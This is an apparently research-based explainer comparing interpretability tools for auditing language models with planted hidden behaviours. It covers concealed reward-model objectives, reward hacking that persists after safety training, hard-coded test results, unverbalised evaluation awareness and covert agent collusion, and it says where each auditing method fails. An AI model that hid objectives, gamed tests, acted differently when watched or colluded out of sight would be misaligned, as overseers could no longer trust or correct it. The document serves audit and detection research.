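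An auditor who has both versions of a model can check whether an edit is close to constant across inputs. The auditor measures the activation differences on varied texts, checks how well their average describes them, and then adds that average to the original model. If the original then behaves like the fine-tuned version, the average is worth interpreting. Otherwise, an important part of the edit probably depends on the input, and a description of the average will leave that part out. Even a successful test covers only the prompts used, so it could miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in them.

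## What each reading finds and misses in safety audits

To score an audit method, researchers need to know what it should have found. They know this for a model organism because they planted the behaviour themselves, but for a production model they have to rely on indirect evidence, sometimes from another interpretability tool.

### A hidden objective

Marks and colleagues trained a model to please reward models, which score answers during training. They first trained it on fabricated documents about a study that had supposedly found 52 biases in all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

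The Anthropic researchers who introduced the J-lens applied it to this model at the start of its responses. The prompts were neutral (such as "What is 17 times 23?"), touched on a bias (such as a request for a banana bread recipe), or asked the model about itself. On all three kinds, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens in the middle layers. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without the objective. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the trained model.

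Including the later layers revealed a concept that vocabulary projection missed. But the researchers knew which two words to count. Most of the other top tokens were words such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant", so an auditor without a clean model for comparison could easily overlook those two.

SAEs have a mixed record on the same objective. In 2025, Anthropic gave the model to four teams in a blind auditing game. Three teams worked out the objective, partly by finding SAE features that were highly active on the incriminating training documents. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not. Bricken and colleagues later used AI agents as auditors. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one trained on data without the fabricated documents. The SAE may have mainly helped the auditors search the training data.

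Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the audit with a new tool. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two networks that start as copies of the audited model. The verbaliser V receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The reconstructor R receives only the description and tries to recover h. Training minimises the average of

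|h − R(V(h))|²

A description is good if it lets R identify the activation. As with an SAE, the training does not use the activation's effects in later layers.

Agents with an NLA found the hidden objective without access to the training data. An SAE trained on general text had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias, and it didn't reliably help. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model described the reward-model objective, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only specific biases.

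The verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned about the fabricated study. Its descriptions could come partly from that memory rather than the activation. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to know whether the model has learned about the study, but it weakens the evidence that the activation itself contained the objective.

### Before and after safety training

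MacDiarmid and colleagues made a model organism that cheats on coding tasks to get a high score, a behaviour called reward hacking. The Anthropic researchers applied the J-lens to four checkpoints of the model, saved at different stages of training. They used 40 ordinary coding prompts and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared in the top ten tokens.

| Checkpoint | Behaviour | Deception words in the J-lens |
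|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary | Almost none |
| After training on documents about reward hacks | Not yet trained to use the hacks | Many |
| After reinforcement learning on coding | Often cheats, and misbehaves more broadly | Most |
| After safety training | Behaves well in chat, but still misbehaves when coding as an agent | Fewer, but still present |

One prompt was a request for a function that checks credit card numbers. The researchers forced the response to begin with "I". At that word, the baseline's top tokens included "code" and "request", while those of the other three checkpoints included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud".

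The lens was useful for the final checkpoint, whose good behaviour in chat could have misled an auditor. But the words were already common before the model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. They may partly reflect the subject of the training documents, and comparison with the baseline can't rule this out because the baseline wasn't trained on those documents. A better comparison would be a model trained on documents that describe the same hacks but say the model avoids them.

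On non-coding prompts, the J-lens showed no signal at any checkpoint. The researchers consider this consistent with coding-specific misalignment. That explanation fits the final checkpoint better than the previous one, which misbehaved more broadly. An auditor who tested the final checkpoint only in ordinary conversation would have found nothing wrong in its answers or its J-lens readouts.

### Benchmarks with many hidden behaviours

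*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests, and further training had taught it not to confess. An AI agent questioned the model, with or without an extra tool, and submitted ten guesses at the behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

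The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using conversation alone. The most effective tools used another language model to write many varied prompts, without examining the audited model's internals. The best of these tools had the audited model continue pieces of raw text, which raised success to 58.0%. The logit lens and SAEs helped little, and steering the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%.

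The results depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. Tools that use a model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. When that training explicitly penalised confessions, the same tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

An SAE did help in some cases. The agent found one model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by conversation, but in 8 of 16 with an SAE. SAE features for AI governance and criticism of governments led it to ask about AI policy. With an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the agent found the scepticism in 14 of 16 runs.

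Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE gave relevant features, for the input and output formats of programming problems, but they identified only the subject and not what the model did with it. The agents went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

*The Model Organism Lottery* tested how far such results depend on training. It compared 61 small models across three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in military contexts. Models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but activation oracles gave the right answer on average 41.1% of the time for directly trained models and 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. SAEs gave so little usable signal that the paper left them out of its main results.

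The tools also worked better when they could compare a model with its version from before the training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses the same kind of comparison, keeping only the strongest direction in each weight change, and reports large improvements on the AuditBench models trained on documents. Auditors of commercial models often have no suitable earlier version.

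### Eighteen claims about Claude

The Anthropic researchers also compared the J-lens, an SAE and an NLA on six transcripts from the production model Claude Opus 4.6. An auditing agent received a transcript and a set of claims about what had happened inside the model, 18 in all. It could apply one of the tools at any token. A judge model then gave each answer up to five points for correctness and up to five for the quality of its evidence.

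The agent with the J-lens did about as well as the agent with the NLA on four of the six transcripts. These four covered recognising a test, planning a rhyme, misreporting a calculator's output, and repeatedly writing a maths answer the model had worked out to be wrong. The J-lens did modestly better than the SAE on four claims and worse on one.

The J-lens did much worse than the NLA on the other two transcripts. In one, the prompt contained a function that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd number. The model answered 42. The agent had to say whether the model registered that its answer achieved a hidden goal, and whether it suspected a test. The J-lens gave "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent considered suggestive but inconclusive. A list of words can't express that the model noticed a reward and chose its answer to obtain it, even if the list includes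 "reward". Across this transcript's claims, the agent averaged 4.5 with the J-lens and 10.0 with the NLA.

In the other transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka alone at night, and the model replied in Russian. One claim was that the model represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no Russian-related tokens before that word, so the agent rejected the claim. The agent's average was 6.0 with the J-lens and 9.9 with the NLA.

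The comparison is seriously flawed because the correct answers came from the NLA study. This gave the NLA an advantage, and some of the J-lens's apparent errors could be NLA errors.

For the two transcripts where the J-lens did badly, other evidence partly supports the NLA. In one, the model still replied in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They later found training examples that paired an English translation of a prompt with a reply in the original language, which could have taught the model to guess a user's native language. For the reward transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did when they steered it with a random vector. The J-lens probably missed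 something in both cases, but these tests don't confirm every detail of the NLA's claims.

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has read. One description of a passage on Korean history named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several tokens are more often true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a false description can still contain enough information to identify an activation, so accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the description is correct.

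A different tool might also have produced different answers for the test. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same activations to an NLA and an activation oracle and found that their answers shared only a minority of concepts.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests for Qwen3-8B with answers that don't depend on an interpretability tool. In one test, a symbol marked the correct option in 30 multiple-choice questions and then a wrong option in the last. If the model answered the last question wrongly, the researchers removed the misleading mark and ran the model again to see whether the mark had caused the error. A judge tried to determine the same thing from the natural language autoencoder's description.

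The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first fifth of the NLA's training, and none of the researchers' improvements to the NLA clearly raised it. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. An auditor can test whether a hint caused an answer by removing the hint and rerunning the model.

Two other tests involved identifying the period when a book was written and the method used to reach a maths answer. Scores on both fell later in training while reconstruction continued to improve, so a lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a better audit tool.

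### Detecting evaluation awareness

Models can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards whether an interaction was a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of interactions in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor who counted only these unprompted remarks would have thought that evaluation awareness had fallen.

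The Anthropic researchers used the J-lens to calculate an evaluation-awareness score for each token position:

score = (average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation") − (average log-probability of 100 unrelated words)

An NLA and a grader had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts of Opus 4.6 as showing awareness that the model didn't express. The researchers compared these with 594 unflagged positions, using the J-lens score averaged over the middle layers. The score had an AUC of 0.853, meaning that a randomly chosen flagged position scored higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one 85.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This AUC measures how well the J-lens agrees with the flags from the NLA and grader, so an error shared by both would count as a success.

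Three further checks don't rely on the NLA's labels:

- **Steering.** The score rose when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered away from it, on all six test suites.
- **Realism.** Rewriting test prompts to look more like real use lowered the average score on all eleven suites, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.
- **Real use.** Of 16 evaluations, 12 scored higher than internal coding sessions and 10 scored higher than ordinary conversations.

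The steering check is somewhat circular, because the added vector came from prompts that mention testing and could directly raise test-related words in the readout. The realism check is more convincing. But all three checks compare averages over many transcripts, and an auditor may need to know whether the model recognised one specific test.

The model organism for unverbalised awareness makes that question testable. It is a version of Qwen3.5-27B trained to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. Researchers then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations, using detectors built on the original model so that none could have learned what the sign meant. The table gives the detectors' AUCs just before the model began to reason, on real user conversations (WildChat), reasoning questions (BBH) and two sets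 of prompts for studying evaluation awareness.

| Detector | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's J-lens score | 0.676 | 0.542 | 0.519 | 0.446 | 0.531 |
| J-lens, best of 22 scores | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Linear probe, best of 10 | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Activation oracle, best of 18 questions and layers | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

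The medians for the best detectors are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose those detectors by their results on these same labels. The BBH results may also reflect the wording of the prompts, which began with either "Answer" or "Make". That first word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

Anthropic's score may have done poorly partly because of what the section sign measures. The organism wrote the section sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on 5.0% of harmful requests from a safety benchmark. The organism responded mainly to the format of test questions, whereas the words "fictional" and "simulation" describe invented scenarios. A score with a broader list of words did better but still performed close to chance on Triggers, so the choice of words doesn't fully explain the low result.

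The sign is also an imperfect label for evaluation recognition, since the model organism rarely wrote it on tasks with tools, even when told that it was being evaluated. Still, the organism relied on fairly obvious cues, and detectors that perform poorly with those cues seem unlikely to reliably identify recognition based on subtler ones.

### Four kinds of error

These audits went wrong in four main ways, and each calls for a different check.

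| Error | Where it commonly arises | Wrong conclusion | Second reading that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed concept | Logit lens well before the last layer; J-lens for concepts without a one-token name; SAE whose training data lacked the concept; NLA at an unsuitable layer | The model has no such objective | A different tool at several layers; a comparison of outputs with an earlier version |
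| Misleading label | SAE features named after the text that activates them; steering vectors named after their prompts; details in NLA descriptions | The model has a hidden behaviour other than its real one | Steering the audited model and a clean model with the same vector |
| True concept, wrong role | Any readout of activations | The model intends something it has only read about or noticed | Changing the prompt; swapping or ablating the concept, with controls |
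| False alarm | Word lists that are too broad; low thresholds; invented NLA claims | A harmless model is misaligned | The same reading on a clean model and on matched harmless prompts |

Reading a single layer can miss concepts. Bazzani and Mossing tested models that had learned to keep a word secret. For six of the words, their NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer than from the later layer it was trained on. Trying several layers helps, but two tools that both produce single words could still miss the same concept, whereas a test of behaviour isn't limited to single words.

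Misleading labels probably explain why honesty steering did so badly in AuditBench. The vector came from pairs of honest and dishonest responses, so "honesty" was a reasonable name for it. But steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating. Auditors could check for this by adding the same vector to a model with no hidden behaviour. If that model also confesses, confessions under steering are poor evidence of misalignment.

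**Mistaking a concept's role** is a harder error to notice because the readout correctly identifies the concept. In an audit of Opus 4.6, a calculator returned a wrong result, and the model gave the right answer without mentioning the discrepancy. The J-lens showed "hiding" before the calculator had returned anything. The Anthropic researchers attribute this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private, but an auditor could read it as a plan to deceive the user.

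Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied what appears to be the same scenario with an NLA. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only when the model wrote its answer. By tracing the estimated effects of SAE features on that answer, the researchers found that the model had worked out the sum before using the calculator, and that its own result influenced the answer more than the calculator's did. To test the role of "hiding", an auditor could remove the statement about private tool calls and see whether the word disappears while the behaviour remains.

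The NLA made a similar error when it flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions for evaluation awareness. Both were conversations about designing evaluations.

False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) looked for words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in the J-lens readouts of AI agents secretly instructed to work together against their task. The words appeared in the readouts of 86 of 100 colluding agents, but also in those of 33 of 100 agents given the same tasks with honest instructions. If one agent in a hundred colluded, only about 3% of the agents flagged by these words would be colluders.

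Some of these alarms may identify the right concept but the wrong role for it, since an honest agent could be thinking about misrepresentation in order to prevent it. Narrower signs worked better. Words for remorse appeared in 51 colluders but only 3 honest agents. In 35 of 50 runs with collusion, the colluding pair shared one of the concepts and neither of the other two agents had it. Any pair showed this pattern in 4 of 50 honest runs.

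Molinari and Bettineschi also tested whether agents use the concepts the J-lens shows. In a card game, one agent secretly signalled the card count to another through ordinary conversation. Swapping the J-lens coordinates for "hot" and "negative" made the receiver misread 57% of negative counts as hot, up from 2% without the swap. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect. This is strong evidence that the receiver used those concepts, but it doesn't show that an agent with "fraud" in its readout is committing fraud.

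### When an audit finds nothing

The weight of a null result depends on how often the audit would have found the behaviour if it had been there. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden behaviour. Let s be the share of such behaviours the audit detects and f the share of harmless models it flags. If the audit finds nothing, the probability becomes

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

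Suppose the probability p that a model has a hidden behavior is 10% before an audit, and the audit gives no false alarms. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, activation oracles had an average detection rate of 41.1% for directly trained models and 16.3% for models that learned by imitation. If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls to 6.1% at the first rate and 8.5% at the second. In a real audit, nobody knows which rate applies, if either does.

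The detection rate also depends on how well researchers built the tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced AuditBench's honesty steering with a vector made from new examples and added in a different way. On the models trained on documents, the detection rate rose from 35–39% to 83–91%, compared with 42–44% without steering. The original tool's poor result was therefore weak evidence against honesty steering in general.

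An auditor may also fail to use a good tool. AuditBench agents that could ask the model to continue raw text did not do so in two-thirds of their runs. Much of the improvement from tools that wrote the prompts automatically probably came from solving this problem.

A model's internal states can also be hard to detect at the token positions chosen for analysis. In the blackmail test, fewer Opus 4.6 transcripts showed evaluation awareness in the NLA's descriptions than in the model's own written statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. But the NLA's descriptions didn't mention testing even for tokens next to a written statement by the model that it was being tested.

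Researchers have also used null results as evidence of what a model believes. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to accept false statements in its prompt, then used the J-lens to look for words related to falsity. It found no sign that the model considered the statements false. The model may have believed them, but the lens was fitted to the original model, so it may instead have missed disbelief that the trained model represented differently. The result would be more convincing if the same lens found such words in a model known to be only pretending to accept false statements.

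The Anthropic researchers don't claim that the J-lens reveals all misaligned reasoning. They suggest that a model might perform a well-practised behaviour automatically, without representing it in a form it could put into words. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda expects the J-lens to be useful mainly for generating hypotheses.

An audit team can estimate its detection rate by planting behaviours in copies of the model it is auditing. The team should use several training methods and include behaviours that appear only in certain contexts, and the members searching for them should not know which copies were changed. Finding nothing in the original model is little evidence that it is safe if the audit missed most of the planted behaviours. If the audit found nearly all of them, the null result is stronger evidence that the model has no similar behaviours, but it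 may still be little evidence against an objective that developed gradually during ordinary training.
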